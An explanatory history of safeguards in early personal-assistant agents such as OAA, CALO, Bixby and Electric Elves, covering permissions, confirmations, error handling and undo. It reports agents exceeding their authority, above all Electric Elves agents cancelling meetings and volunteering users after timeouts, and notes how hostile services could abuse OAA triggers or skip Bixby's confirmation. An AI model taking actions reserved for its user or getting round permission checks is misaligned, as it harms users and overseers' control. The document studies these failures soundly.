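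Comparing an action's effects with the constraints takes little computation. The work grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraints, so an action with five effects and constraints with forty terms would need about 200 comparisons. The effect on the search for a plan is harder to predict. Refusing actions can speed up the search by leaving fewer possibilities to examine, but the remaining safe plans may be much longer, and in some cases the search might never end. Precautions such as backing up files also give the planner more goals to achieve.

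Tidying up can also fail when a tidy plan exists, because the planner adds cleanup steps only after it has found a plan that achieves the user's goal. If two actions would achieve the goal and the planner chooses the one whose mess is permanent, it cannot clean up afterward. Going back to choose a different action could fix this, but the planner might have to search through every possible plan. Weld and Etzioni had not met the problem in the cases they tried, because most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are easy to reverse, but payments and sent messages often aren't.

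They had considered a more general approach, in which the agent scores every possible outcome and looks for the best plan. They rejected it partly because an agent may have to examine all the plans to know which is best. Under their constraints, the agent only has to find an acceptable plan.

The most serious limitation for an assistant that uses other people's services is how much information the planner needs. Weld and Etzioni assumed that it has complete and correct information about the starting state, that nothing else changes the world while it works, and that every action has predictable effects. Somebody also has to list everything each action changes. These requirements are feasible for a few dozen file commands on one computer, but much harder to meet for a travel site, where other customers are buying seats and the company can change its cancellation policy overnight. Weld and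 Etzioni presented the constraints as an example of how one might make agents safe, and did not claim to have found the right method.

Researchers on web services later tried to check whole combinations of services. In *Simulation, Verification and Automated Composition of Web Services* (2002), Srini Narayanan and Sheila McIlraith started from descriptions in DAML-S, a language that could state a service's preconditions and effects as well as its inputs and outputs. They translated these descriptions into Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from place to place as steps run. A program could then search a net for bad states, such as a deadlock in which a hotel waits for payment while the payment service waits for the hotel's confirmation. This search became much harder as the descriptions grew more expressive. The same year, McIlraith and Tran Cao Son described a different method in *Adapting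 Golog for Composition of Semantic Web Services*. Their software worked from general-purpose procedures and the user's constraints. During planning, it called the services that only gathered information and simulated those that would change the world, so it could plan a trip around real flight times without buying a ticket.

### What the checks depended on

All of these checks relied on the assistants' declarations, which left out a great deal. An OAA solvable did not state what had to be true before the agent acted or what would change afterwards. OAA's facilitator could not have enforced a rule against deleting files without a backup, because solvables did not show which agents deleted files. CALO did better, since its procedures could have preconditions and its tasks declared the resources they consumed. Bixby's actions declared what they returned and which category they belonged to. Those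 declarations distinguished a booking from a search, but did not show that the booking carried a $50 no-show fee.

Bixby's categories also had an unsafe default. If a developer did not give an action a category, Bixby treated it as a Search, which Samsung's documentation describes as having no side effects. If a florist's developer forgot to mark an action as a transaction, Bixby would have put an order for a dozen roses in the same category as a request for the weather, with no reason to handle it more carefully. The mistake would matter even more if Bixby tried out different readings of an ambiguous request on real services, as Viv's patent proposed. A safer default would have been to assume that an action without a category had side effects. Bixby would then have asked users some unnecessary questions, but a developer who forgot the category would probably have noticed them during testing.

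Even a complete declaration was only a claim by whoever wrote it. The planner could check that a booking service was declared to return a booking, but not that the restaurant would hold the table. If a caterer had declared an upper limit of $1,000 and then billed $1,300, CALO's arithmetic would have been correct, but the user would still have gone over budget. A service could also behave differently from its declaration after an update, or because its developer intended it to. Viv's records of past failures might eventually have exposed an unreliable service, but only after it had failed some users.

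The checks also began after the assistant had interpreted the request, so they could miss a misreading. In "Book dinner for four near my hotel on Thursday", the language component might take "four" as the time. The plan would then have a restaurant, a date and a time, all of the right types. It would lack the party size, so Bixby would ask for it, and the user would say "four" again. Every check would pass, and Dana would get an email about dinner at four o'clock.

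## Who decided what the assistant was allowed to do?

Even if the dinner plan passed every check, someone had to authorize the assistant to book a table and email Dana in the user's name. The value of a permission depends on who grants it, how narrow it is, when it ends and whether a dishonest service could get around it. In OAA, each service's programmer set the rules. CALO left most of them to the user, and Bixby divided the job among users, developers and Samsung.

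### OAA: services open to every agent

The last part of an OAA solvable was a list of permissions. In SRI International's sample mail agent, the solvable that stores the number of the latest message has this form:

```
solvable(last_message(MessageNum),
         [type(data), single_value(true)],
         [write(true)])
```

The final pair of square brackets holds the permissions. `call` lets agents request a service, and `write` lets them change stored facts. This solvable has `write` turned on, so other agents could change the stored number. The solvable for sending mail has an empty permissions list, so it uses the defaults. In version 2.0, the defaults left `call` on and `write` off, so any agent connected to the facilitator could send email.

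Each permission was either true or false for all agents, including the one that declared the solvable, so a programmer could not let the calendar agent send email without also letting an agent that read web pages send it. The developer's guide calls the scheme "extremely simple, and limited" and says that SRI expected to extend it.

The OAA patent by Cheyer and colleagues describes a finer scheme, and the two documents also give different defaults:

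| | Developer's guide, version 2.0 | Patent |
|---|---|---|
| Whom a permission can cover | All agents or none | The declaring agent, selected agents or everyone |
| Default for requesting a service | Open to everyone | Open to everyone |
| Default for changing stored data | Closed to everyone | Open to everyone |

The guide is better evidence of what programmers could use, since a patent may cover designs that its inventors never built. The disagreement about stored data probably made little difference, because programmers very commonly turned `write` on. In both documents, the riskier permission is on by default, so any agent could ask any other to send an email or a fax unless a programmer turned it off.

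A programmer could add a check inside the service itself. The OAA library gave each service the address of the agent making the request, so the mail agent's code could have refused addresses it did not recognise. But an address only identified a connection and did not show who had written the program at the other end. Names were even less reliable as identification, because each agent set its own and two agents could share one.

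These permission lists did not include the user. The office assistant did check the user's identity in one situation. When it telephoned someone to play a message, the person who answered first had to prove their identity on the keypad.

All this was tolerable because the developers of each OAA system's programs trusted one another. SRI's researchers wrote most of the agents in their prototypes. When they used an outside website, a colleague wrote the wrapper that connected it to the facilitator. Cheyer and colleagues also wanted programs from separate companies to work together, and the permissions would have been much too loose for that.

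Several of the library's features depended on agents being trustworthy. A requester could use the `flush_events` setting to discard every lower-priority request waiting at the agent it was calling. Any agent could also declare itself a meta-agent and advise the facilitator on which service should get a job. A reservation company could have used that to send itself every booking. Because agents registered their own words, a hostile one could also have given a common word a misleading meaning.

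*Triggers* gave agents still more power over each other by letting one agent leave standing instructions with another. Each trigger paired a condition with an action, as in "When mail arrives for me about security, notify me immediately." The condition could concern a message between agents, a change in stored data, the time, or an event specific to one service, such as new mail. The agent holding the trigger only had to recognise the condition, and the facilitator then found agents to carry out the action. Once a fax agent joined the system, a user could therefore ask for new mail to go to Bill Smith's fax machine.

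An agent had to declare that it would accept triggers on service-specific events. The other kinds of trigger needed no declaration, and version 2.0 gave agents no way to refuse them. A trigger on messages could match every message an agent sent or received, so a hostile program could have placed one on the mail agent and had the user's correspondence forwarded to itself. The forwarding request would have come from the mail agent, so a service that checked the requester's address would probably have found a familiar one.

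A programmer could limit a trigger to a set number of firings, and a time trigger could have an end date. Permissions, however, lasted until somebody changed them.

### CALO: standing advice from the user

CALO's users could give it *advice*, which meant standing instructions of two kinds. The first kind told the assistant how to do a task. "Avoid rescheduling meetings with Bill" influenced which procedure it chose, while "Get approval for purchases from Ray or Tom" limited the names it could fill in as the approver within a procedure.

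The second class covered autonomy, or how much the assistant could do without asking. "Obtain permission before scheduling any meetings after 5:00" required the user's approval for a kind of action. "Let me choose airline flights" reserved a decision for the user. These rules were far narrower than OAA's permissions, since they could depend on a meeting's time or attendees.

CALO's advice grew out of earlier work at SRI by Karen Myers and David Morley, including a 2003 book chapter on directing agents through policies. *Directing Agent Communities* (Myers and Morley, 2001) describes a prototype called TIGER, in which a human supervisor directed simulated trucks and helicopters after a hurricane. TIGER ran on a forerunner of SPARK and used the same kind of procedures, though CALO may have differed in its details.

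A permission rule in TIGER had two parts. One described the situation in which the rule applied: what the agent believed, which goal it was pursuing and what it was already doing. The other described the actions that needed approval. To make such descriptions possible, the people who wrote procedures tagged them with *features*, such as `Abandon`, and labelled their variables with *roles*, such as `Current-Task`. The rule about late meetings might look like this in simplified form:

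```
Situation:        any
Needs approval:   procedures with the feature Schedule-Meeting
                  where Start-Time is later than 5:00 pm
```

The program that carried out the procedures first ranked the ones that suited the situation. Before running the highest-ranked one, it checked it against the permission rules and, if a rule applied, asked the supervisor. If the supervisor refused, the program went on to the next procedure, until it found one it could use or ran out.

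Suppose a colleague asks for a meeting this week. The assistant's first choice is Thursday at 5:30, so it asks the user, who refuses. Its second choice is Friday at 10:00, which needs no approval, so it books that. The program handled reserved decisions more simply. When the procedure reached a reserved variable, such as the flight, the program asked the user to choose.

Because these checks happened at run time, they could use real values, such as the actual time of the meeting. The drawback is that the assistant could stop to ask a question halfway through a task. A user might turn down every available flight after the assistant had already paid the conference fee.

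The assistant was allowed to do anything that no rule covered. Myers and Morley chose this default because they wanted agents to do most of their work independently. If a user never thought to restrict purchases, no advice would have protected her money. However, CALO's procedures also had built-in points at which the assistant asked the user for information or confirmation.

The rules also depended on the tags. If somebody wrote a procedure for moving meetings and forgot to tag it with `Schedule-Meeting`, the assistant could move a three o'clock meeting to six o'clock without asking.

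Advice about method was less binding. Myers and Morley (2002), in *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*, explain that they had first treated it as a filter, which discarded every procedure that broke a relevant rule. Two contradictory rules could then leave the agent with nothing to do. They replaced the filter with a score for each procedure:

score = total priority of the rules it follows − total priority of the rules it breaks

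Suppose a client wants to meet when the user is due to see Bill. The advice to avoid rescheduling Bill has priority 3, and advice to accept meetings with clients has priority 5. Moving Bill's meeting scores 5 − 3 = 2 and turning down the client scores 3 − 5 = −2, so the assistant moves Bill's meeting.

This is a sensible way to treat a preference about Bill, but a poor way to treat the rule that Ray or Tom must approve purchases, because that rule is a control on spending. If CALO scored advice as TIGER did, enough contrary advice could have overridden the rule. Myers and Morley say that rules about autonomy cannot conflict in this way, presumably because each rule could only add a question, not remove one.

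Following advice could also lead an agent to do things the supervisor hadn't mentioned. In one example, the supervisor tells the agents to take on medical emergencies that affect more than five people, but every vehicle is busy when one occurs. The only available response was to ignore the emergency, and the filter would have ruled that out. The revised TIGER could free a vehicle by delaying or abandoning its current task, provided the task was not nearly finished and the emergency had at least equal priority. The supervisor would probably have wanted this, but it meant that an instruction to do one job also gave permission to drop another. A supervisor who objected could add a permission rule, such as one from the 2001 paper that required approval before an agent abandoned a survey with a priority above 3.

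An approval covered a single action, but advice applied until the user changed it. Users could also limit advice to certain situations. None of this restrained a dishonest service, because advice governed only the assistant's choices.

### When the user didn't answer

If a rule requires permission and the user is asleep or on a plane, the assistant presumably must wait, so silence counts as a refusal. TIGER's supervisors could avoid some of these delays by limiting a rule to times when they could be reached. One example told agents to consult the supervisor about where to put staging bases "when in radio contact", so an agent out of contact could choose for itself.

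One part of CALO treated silence in the opposite way. When its team-coordination component estimated that someone was likely to miss a deadline, it could ask whether they would finish and give the task to a colleague if they said no or did not reply in time. In CALO's sample scenario, Dave has a full calendar and is behind with two demonstrations sixty hours before a sponsor's visit, and the assistant gives one of them to Alice.

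The component made this decision with a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a mathematical model for choosing actions when a program cannot see the true state. It could not observe whether Dave would finish, so it kept an estimate of the probability that he would and updated it as evidence came in. It then looked for the policy with the best expected result.

Suppose, in a much simplified example with invented numbers, that a missed demonstration loses 10 points and moving one unnecessarily loses 3. If Dave has a 50 percent chance of missing the deadline, leaving the task with him has an expected loss of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and moving it has an expected loss of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the assistant should move it. If the chance is only 10 percent, the expected losses are 1 for leaving the task and 2.7 for moving it, so the assistant should leave it with Dave. An unanswered question is evidence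 that Dave is overloaded, and could be enough to make moving the task the better choice.

*Adjustable Autonomy Challenges in Personal Assistant Agents* (Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues, 2003), by some of the same researchers, discussed this difference in general terms, as one between user-based and agent-based autonomy. CALO had both. The user's advice determined when the assistant had to ask, while the coordination component itself determined when to stop waiting.

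There is a good case for acting without a reply when the whole team depends on the task. The assistant may know more than Dave does about who is waiting for his work, and Alice can hand the demonstration back if he turns out to be free. But the authority to reassign the demonstration came from cost estimates built into the system, which Dave may never have seen. The same approach would be much harder to defend for payments, and CALO's scenario doesn't use it for them. When the company is slow to pay a conference fee, the assistant recommends using the user's own credit card and charges it only after she agrees.

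### Viv and Bixby: confirming the final step

When Kittlaus ordered flowers in the early demonstration of Viv, he had to tap once more before the purchase went through. Bixby built this step into the platform. Developers supplied their services in packages called *capsules*, and a capsule that sold something could use separate kinds of action to start an order, change it and commit it. Bixby asked for *confirmation* before committing the order, pausing for the user to approve or refuse that particular action. A user buying roses could therefore change the number of stems or the delivery address several times before any money was at risk.

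This was one of the narrowest permissions in these systems. It covered one order and ended when the order went through. Bixby asked for it once it had the price and the address, so the user could look at the actual order, whereas CALO's users had to imagine in advance what they might object to.

Bixby paused for confirmation, but developers decided which actions triggered the pause. Since an unlabelled action counted as a Search, a dishonest developer could have avoided the confirmation by leaving off the label. Developers also designed the confirmation screen, and Bixby had no independent way to check whether a florist who displayed a price of $40 would charge $60.

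Confirmation also didn't protect information that left the phone before the final step. To find restaurants near the user's hotel, Bixby had to give the restaurant service a location. This was only a Search, but it could reveal where the user would be staying on Thursday. Capsules had to declare some kinds of access to personal data, such as the user's profile. Such a declaration is much broader than a confirmation, because it covers a kind of data rather than a particular use of it.

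Services that required an account, such as a money-transfer company, needed a further permission. Bixby supported OAuth, a common standard for giving one program limited access to an account on another. The user signs in with the service, which issues a *token*, a string of characters that the program uses in place of a password. The service decides what the token allows and when it expires, so one company's token might only allow reading a balance for an hour, while another's might allow payments for a year. Bixby's confirmation step was separate, so a token that allowed payments did not itself require the user to approve each one. OAuth also doesn't protect an account from the company that runs it, which already has access.

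Samsung's main defence against dishonest developers was to review capsules before offering them to the public. OAA and CALO had no real equivalent, and hardly needed one while their own researchers supplied most of the software. A reviewer could notice that a florist had labelled an order as a Search. Problems introduced after approval would be much harder to catch, because a capsule could call the developer's own web server, and the developer could later change what that server did.

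## What happened when a step failed?

The dinner booking can still fail after the user approves it. There may be no service that takes bookings for the restaurant, or the reservation service may report that the restaurant is full. The service may not reply at all, so the assistant can't tell whether the user has a table. Or it may confirm a table for the wrong night. The planner-based assistants had reasonable ways to handle missing services and reported errors. They handled missing replies less well, and none had a general way to undo a step that had already run.

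### No service for the step

In OAA, a goal that matched no agent's template failed unless somebody had prepared for this, for example by adding a "lookup" meta-agent that the facilitator could consult. SRI International describes a case in which such a meta-agent starts several programs that can do the job.

Large installations could also connect several facilitators in a tree. A requester could have its facilitator pass a goal up the tree if no local agent matched. In SRI's illustration, the goal goes up two levels and down two before it reaches a suitable agent. The answer includes that agent's identity, so later requests can go straight to it. Facilitators did not pass goals on by default, so if no local agent matched and the programmer had forgotten the setting, the request failed even when a neighbouring facilitator had a suitable agent.

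Sometimes every service is available but no combination of them meets the user's requirements. CALO's developers described a scenario in which a sponsor wants to visit a manager called Helen for a project review. The assistant cannot fit everything into the day, so it offers three agendas that each relax some requirement. Helen rejects them all, and the assistant suggests ways to make the problem easier, such as shortening the presentations or extending the day. She drops one demonstration and has Dave stand in for Joe, and the assistant produces new agendas for her to choose from. If it had only reported that it failed, Helen would have had to work out for herself which requirements to give up.

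### Errors that a service reported

OAA took its treatment of failure from Prolog, in which a goal either fails or succeeds, possibly with several solutions. If a later goal fails, Prolog returns to an earlier one and tries its next solution, a process called *backtracking*. For example, if the restaurant search for the dinner request finds two restaurants and the first is full, the booking goal fails. Prolog then goes back to the search and tries the second restaurant, and the programmer does not have to write any code for the retry.

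Backtracking is safe for steps that only look up information, but not for steps such as bookings, because it resets only the program's variables. If the program books a table and then fails to find a taxi, it may go back and book a table at another restaurant without cancelling the first booking.

Languages such as C, Visual Basic and Delphi have no backtracking, so their OAA libraries used lists instead. A mail service returned a list containing the completed goal if it had sent the message, and an empty list, `[]`, if it had failed. For questions, `[]` is ambiguous. If a program asks which hotel the user has booked for Thursday, `[]` could mean that there is no booking or that the service could not read its database. An assistant that assumes there is no booking might reserve a second room. Cheyer and colleagues describe a better reply for one such problem, a status report that the service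 is unavailable.

Bixby let developers be more specific. An action's declaration could list named errors, which Samsung's documentation calls checked errors, and attach a response to each. A simplified declaration for the dinner booking might look like this:

```
action (BookTable) {
  output (Booking) {
    throws {
      error (RestaurantFull) {
        on-catch {
          replan { intent { goal: FindRestaurant } }
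        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

When the developer's code raised `RestaurantFull`, Bixby made a new plan with a restaurant search as its goal. Developers could also choose from three other main responses. *Halt* ended the request with a message, which would suit a restaurant that had closed for good. *Prompt* asked the user for another value, such as a later time. *Drop* let Bixby continue without an input, such as a preference for a window seat.

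These responses worked only if the developer had anticipated the error and the code could recognise it. If a restaurant's server returned the same general error message for every problem, the code could not tell a full restaurant from a declined card. Searching for another restaurant would not help if the card was the problem.

Replanning also did not undo completed steps. If Bixby had already booked the table when the email to Dana failed, a new plan might find another way to reach her, but it would have to account for the booking. A plan that started again from the restaurant search could book a second table.

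### Services that did not answer

OAA's facilitator normally waited for every agent it had asked, so an agent that never replied could hold up the requesting program indefinitely. Two agents could also block each other if the first passed a job to the second and the second tried to do it by asking the first. SRI International tells developers to design their networks to avoid such circular requests.

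Programmers could avoid an endless wait by setting a time limit. With `time_limit(10.5)`, the call failed if no answer had arrived after ten and a half seconds. The requesting program received the same result as it would from a refusal. But the agent might still be working, and the facilitator would deliver its answer whenever it came. The program could use the late answer only if its programmer had written extra code to receive it.

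A late reply is at worst wasted when the program asked a question, but it can cause trouble with a booking, which may take effect after the program has given up on it. Suppose the first restaurant's agent is slow and the call fails at 10.5 seconds. The program books a table somewhere else, and at 12 seconds the first restaurant confirms. Unless the programmer wrote the extra code, the user now has two tables and the assistant has a record of only one.

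SRI International's *Open Agent Architecture (OAA) Agent Library Reference Manual* describes a feature that could have stretched this delay to hours. An agent on a handheld computer, or on a robot about to go out of range, could announce that it was disconnecting temporarily. The facilitator would then store requests for it and deliver them when it reconnected. This would suit a message that can wait until tomorrow, but not a taxi order. The manual lists the setting's name as "TBD", so the feature may not have been finished. The basic disconnection routine discarded any data left on the connection, which could include confirmation of a job the agent had just completed.

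SRI supplied a program called Start-It, which monitored the other agents and could automatically restart any that crashed. Its screen showed a green box for an agent that was ready and a red one for an agent that had crashed or was malfunctioning. Restarting an agent restored its service but did not show whether the agent had finished its last job.

When a trigger fired, the resulting request did not require a reply unless the programmer had changed the default, so a failure could go unnoticed. If the notification agent broke down, for example, a user who had asked to be told about new email might stop getting notices and could easily conclude that no email had arrived.

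Cheyer and colleagues acknowledge that a single facilitator was a critical point of failure for the whole system. They proposed keeping several copies of the component that listed services and made plans. This component would give each requester a complete plan to carry out by contacting the other agents directly, so work already under way could continue if a facilitator failed.

### How CALO interpreted silence

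CALO had an *execution monitor* to detect problems with a task before any service reported an error. It estimated the probability that the task would succeed. The task manager, which ran tasks for the user, sent the monitor an update whenever a step began, succeeded or failed, along with the step's results. The task manager could request the current estimate, or the monitor could run continuously and send an alert when the probability fell below a threshold or the task seemed likely to miss its deadline.

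The monitor used models based on the same procedures that SPARK carried out, with added probabilities for whether each step would succeed, what it would produce and how long it would take. It kept its estimate of the task's chance of success current by *particle filtering*, which simulates a task many times and gives more weight to the runs that fit what has actually happened. The estimate is the weighted share of runs that end in success.

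Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. A company has ten days to pay a conference fee, and the monitor simulates the payment 1,000 times. In 600 runs the confirmation arrives during the first five days, in another 300 it arrives at a steady rate over the next five, and in 100 it arrives too late or never. Each day without a confirmation rules out the runs in which one would already have come:

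| Days without confirmation | Runs still possible | Of these, runs that meet the deadline | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| 5 | 400 | 300 | 75% |
| 7 | 280 | 180 | 64% |
| 8 | 220 | 120 | 55% |

With a threshold of 60 percent, the monitor would alert the task manager on the eighth day, although nothing had visibly gone wrong. With an OAA time limit, a programmer would have to choose the eighth day in advance, whereas the monitor could calculate it from the deadline and the usual speed of payment. But its estimates depended on accurate payment probabilities. If the company in fact paid most of its fees on the ninth day, the alert would be a false alarm.

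Helen's scenario includes a late payment of this kind. She has told the assistant that she prefers the company to pay conference fees in advance if there is time. There is enough time, so the assistant asks the procurement department to pay. No confirmation comes, and the assistant eventually concludes that the risk of missing the deadline is too high and proposes paying with Helen's own credit card. When she agrees, it pays the fee, cancels the company's payment and applies for her reimbursement. The reimbursement is late too, so the assistant emails the travel audit office to ask about it.

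The assistant in this story has a second way to pay, asks before using it and cancels the first payment. But the story mentions the card payment before the cancellation, so if the procurement department had already paid and only its confirmation was late, the conference would receive the fee twice. The assistant could prevent this by cancelling first and waiting for an acknowledgement, but then it might miss the deadline.

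CALO's developers wrote the scenario to illustrate their design, not to report a trial. The 2006 version only simulated conference registrations, so it could not show how often a real procurement department would confirm late or fail to cancel in time.

### Steps that ran twice or gave a wrong result

OAA's default of asking every matching agent could produce duplicate faxes as easily as duplicate bookings. The `strategy(action)` setting was the remedy, but the facilitator could not apply it in the same way to every part of a request. Cheyer and colleagues discuss the spoken request "Fax it to Bill Smith's manager", which OAA translates into two goals:

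```
manager('Bill Smith', M), fax(it, M, [])
```

The facilitator was supposed to ask all the directories at once for the manager, `M`, because some might not have the answer, but to try fax agents one at a time. This required it to distinguish questions from actions, and OAA's solvables only roughly indicated which was which.

A single agent could also repeat an action. Agents normally looked for every solution to a goal, and SRI International warns that this could have undesirable side effects, depending on how a programmer had written the service. If Dana has two email addresses, for example, a mail agent might write to both. `strategy(action)` also guarded against this by limiting the result to one solution.

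The setting did not help when a service acted but failed to report its success. Suppose the first fax agent sends the fax, then hits an error and returns `[]`. The facilitator has no solution yet, so it tries the next agent, and the manager gets a second copy. To prevent this, the fax agents would need a shared record of the request, so the second could see that the first had already sent the fax.

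Wrong answers to questions were easier to catch. Cheyer and colleagues suggest a strategy called "math_problem", in which the facilitator sends the same question to several agents and signals a conflict if their answers differ. An assistant could check a restaurant's opening hours this way, but checking a booking this way would mean making several bookings.

All three systems would probably have missed a booking for the wrong night if the restaurant's service reported success. OAA would have received a solution, CALO's monitor would have recorded a completed step, and Bixby would have had no error to respond to. A developer could at least add a check that the confirmed date matches the requested one.

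### Finding out what had happened

OAA gave programmers some help in reconstructing a failure. The library copied a request's label to all the requests that followed from it. The label could be any convenient name, such as `message_request_114`, and agents further down the chain could add their own. If each agent kept a log, a programmer could search the logs for the original label and find every call the request had caused, including those the requester never saw.

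A program could also request a list of the agents that the facilitator had sent the goal to and a list of those that had returned a solution. Two fax agents on the second list would suggest that the manager had received two faxes. If an agent appeared only on the first list, a programmer could not tell from the lists whether it had refused the job, crashed or acted without reporting back. Programmers had to request the lists when they made the call. The lists were also meant for programmers, so a user who wanted to know why a fax had gone out twice would have needed a programmer's help.

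CALO could answer some of its users' questions directly through its explanation component, ICEE (Integrated Cognitive Explanation Environment). In one sample dialogue, a user asks why the assistant is waiting for approval while buying office equipment. It replies that she asked it to make the purchase and had told it always to get two approvals when the price is above $2,500. The screen then offers further questions, such as why the approval step is not finished, when the purchase will be complete and when the assistant learned to buy equipment this way. If the rule is a mistake, the answer to the last question can help the user find the instruction that needs changing.

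These answers came from SPARK's running records of its current tasks, the procedures it was applying to them and the choices it had made. McGuinness and colleagues describe how ICEE extracts this information, builds a formal justification from it and turns the justification into a readable explanation. ICEE could answer the same question by naming the larger task that a step belonged to, the condition that had to be true before the step began, or the condition that would end it. McGuinness and colleagues also studied users' trust in the assistant.

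Because ICEE worked from SPARK's records, it could identify the rule that was holding up a purchase. Its information about other organisations was limited to what they had reported. If a supplier accepted an order and then lost it, ICEE could explain why the assistant had placed the order, but not where the equipment was.

### What could the assistants undo?

Once a step has had a side effect, an assistant usually needs a *compensating action* to undo or offset it. For example, it can cancel a restaurant booking, but this may not completely restore the original situation, since the restaurant could charge a fee.

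CALO came closest to using compensating actions routinely. It could cancel or move meetings in the user's calendar, and in Helen's scenario it cancels the company's payment after finding another way to pay. Each of these actions needed its own procedure, and CALO had no general command to reverse everything a task had done so far.

Cheyer and colleagues propose saving the state of OAA's agents from time to time and returning to the last saved state if an agent fails. This would recover the agents' own data, but it would not undo anything they had done outside the system, and it could cause them to repeat an action. If a mail agent sends a message and then returns to a state saved before it did so, it has no record of sending the message and may send it again.

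A Bixby developer could provide an action that cancelled a booking, and the user could ask for it like any other service, but none of the four responses to an error ran such an action automatically. Some steps also could not be undone. If an email had already given Dana the wrong restaurant, any of these assistants could at most send her a correction.

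## Did the safeguards work in use, and why were these systems displaced?

Nobody seems to have measured how well the safeguards in OAA, CALO or Bixby worked in everyday use. CALO's developers studied whether people found their assistant useful and trustworthy. Samsung put Bixby on many phones but apparently did not publish how often it went wrong. The most detailed evidence comes from Electric Elves, a team of office assistants at the University of Southern California, which cancelled meetings by mistake until developers changed how the assistants decided when to ask.

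### What CALO's developers measured

In 2007, about midway through the project, CALO's developers reported informal studies of parts of their task assistant but no comprehensive evaluation. They said any evaluation would have to measure what a person and the assistant achieved together, which takes long and expensive user studies. Office work also has few objective standards of success, since an agenda that suits one person may annoy another. The developers planned to start using the assistant themselves and to collect data as they went.

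The informal studies did lead to changes. CALO's calendar component learned a user's preferences from the schedules she picked, so its early suggestions were likely to be bad, and users had little patience with them. The developers added a setup stage in which users stated their general preferences. An early design also put the questions about every task in a single window, which confused test users, so the developers gave each task its own window. The separate windows probably made the assistant safer as well as easier to use, because a user who mistakes one task for another may approve the wrong action.

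An annual test also measured how much CALO's learning improved its performance. *Evaluating user-adaptive systems* (Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues, 2009) reports that the calendar component was hard to evaluate because judging its learning required enough data, and there was no fully functional, deployed system to collect it from. *Designing for Usability of an Adaptive Time Management Assistant* (Weber and Yorke-Smith, 2009), a case study of the same kind of tool, treats usability as a condition for getting people to adopt an assistant and keep using it.

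RADAR, the Carnegie Mellon assistant from the same DARPA programme, had a more rigorous test. *Evaluation of an Integrated Multi-Task Machine Learning System* (2007) describes a large study in which one group worked with conventional tools, another with RADAR and a third with a version of RADAR whose learning was switched off. Learning improved overall performance, which is some evidence that such an assistant helped people get work done. But a higher average score doesn't show how often an assistant did something its user would have forbidden, and it could hide a few serious mistakes.

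Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008), in *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents*, studied what influenced the trust of CALO's test users. They were concerned that people would make little use of an assistant whose actions they did not trust. But trust is weak evidence of safety, because people can trust an unreliable assistant until it fails them. And if CALO was still only simulating purchases, these users were not trusting it with their own money.

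### Electric Elves and the cancelled meetings

Electric Elves had real authority, though over small things. Each user had an agent called Friday, which could track the user's location through a GPS receiver on a handheld computer, tell colleagues that the user was running late, delay or cancel meetings, volunteer the user to give a presentation, and order lunch. Milind Tambe, who helped develop Electric Elves, later worked on CALO, whose team-coordination component was derived partly from the software behind Friday.

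Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) report in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* that ten members of a research group used the system heavily between June and December 2000. The agents ran day and night, but their first method of deciding when to ask had already failed.

In that first version, Friday learned from its user. Whenever a decision came up, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether she wanted it to make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program turned the answers into two *decision trees*, branching series of questions that lead to a decision. One tree chose an action, and the other determined whether Friday could take it without asking.

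When the second tree's output was to ask the user, Friday waited until the user answered. Users who were late were often not answering messages either, so colleagues were left waiting in the meeting room. The developers therefore changed Friday to act on its own if the user did not reply within five minutes.

This worked better at first, but Scerri and colleagues list four "dramatic failures" once the system ran around the clock. Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the director of his division because it had drawn too general a rule from its examples. David Pynadath's Friday cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another Friday delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give, because of an overgeneralised rule combined with a timeout.

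The timeout did the most obvious harm. Even after the second decision tree had assigned a decision to the user instead of the agent, the agent made it if the user didn't reply within five minutes. Users can take longer than that to reply for many innocent reasons, such as a lost phone signal.

The repeated delays are a different kind of failure, because Friday was applying its learned rule correctly. Each five-minute delay was reasonable, and a user asked to confirm any one of them might well have agreed, but together they came to about four hours. Checks on single actions, such as Bixby's confirmations and TIGER's permission rules, would miss this unless someone had written a TIGER rule about the number of earlier delays.

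### How the developers repaired it

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe replaced the trees with a *Markov decision process*, a simpler relative of the model that CALO later used for reassigning tasks. Friday now compared whole sequences of actions, such as asking the user, delaying the meeting if she did not answer, asking again and only then deciding alone. At its simplest, the value of a decision made at time t is:

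value = expected quality of the decision at time t − cost of having waited until t

Delaying the meeting reduces the cost of waiting, but inconveniences everybody and so has a cost of its own. To value a sequence, the model averages over the times at which the user might reply. For a small meeting in which the user had an active part, with the user in the office, it gave these results:

| What Friday does | Expected value |
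|---|---|
| Decides at once | 14.8 |
| Asks the user and waits indefinitely | −277 |
| Asks, then decides if there is no answer | 41.9 |
| Asks, delays the meeting, then decides if there is no answer | 42.05 |

The figures are of little use beyond ranking the options. When the user was away from the department, the same model valued waiting indefinitely at about minus 60 million, which doesn't correspond to any real loss a late colleague could cause.

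The new design also addressed the specific mistakes. Wrongly cancelling a meeting now carried a large penalty, so Friday asked the user before cancelling. One long delay scored better than several short ones, and the developers gave a fourth rescheduling of the same meeting an infinite penalty, effectively prohibiting it.

Users could also impose rules. Some forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime. A user who knew that she always answered when she was at her desk could forbid Friday to decide for her there. Friday's policy had to have zero probability of ever breaking a rule. If the rules left no permitted action in some situation, Friday also had to avoid any earlier action that might lead to that situation. The developers proved that their algorithm found the best policy that obeyed the rules, which makes this one of the few safeguards in the period with both a formal guarantee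 and a record of daily use. The guarantee held only within Friday's model of the world, so Friday could still break a rule if the model was wrong about where the user was.

An experiment with the redesigned system shows why absolute rules were necessary. As the developers increased the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, the number of situations in which Friday would ask its user rose and then fell. When the penalty was low, Friday could make good enough decisions alone. When it was very high, Friday's own decisions were poor, but it made them anyway because it could not risk getting no answer. A designer who wants the user's approval for an expensive and urgent action therefore has to require it with a separate rule rather than relying on the agent's calculations.

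Over seven months the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. Most users had about half their meetings delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of those changes without being told to. They also filled five of seven presentation slots on their own. According to Scerri and colleagues, the agents never repeated any of the four failures after the redesign, and most of their remaining errors were asking the user a few minutes too early.

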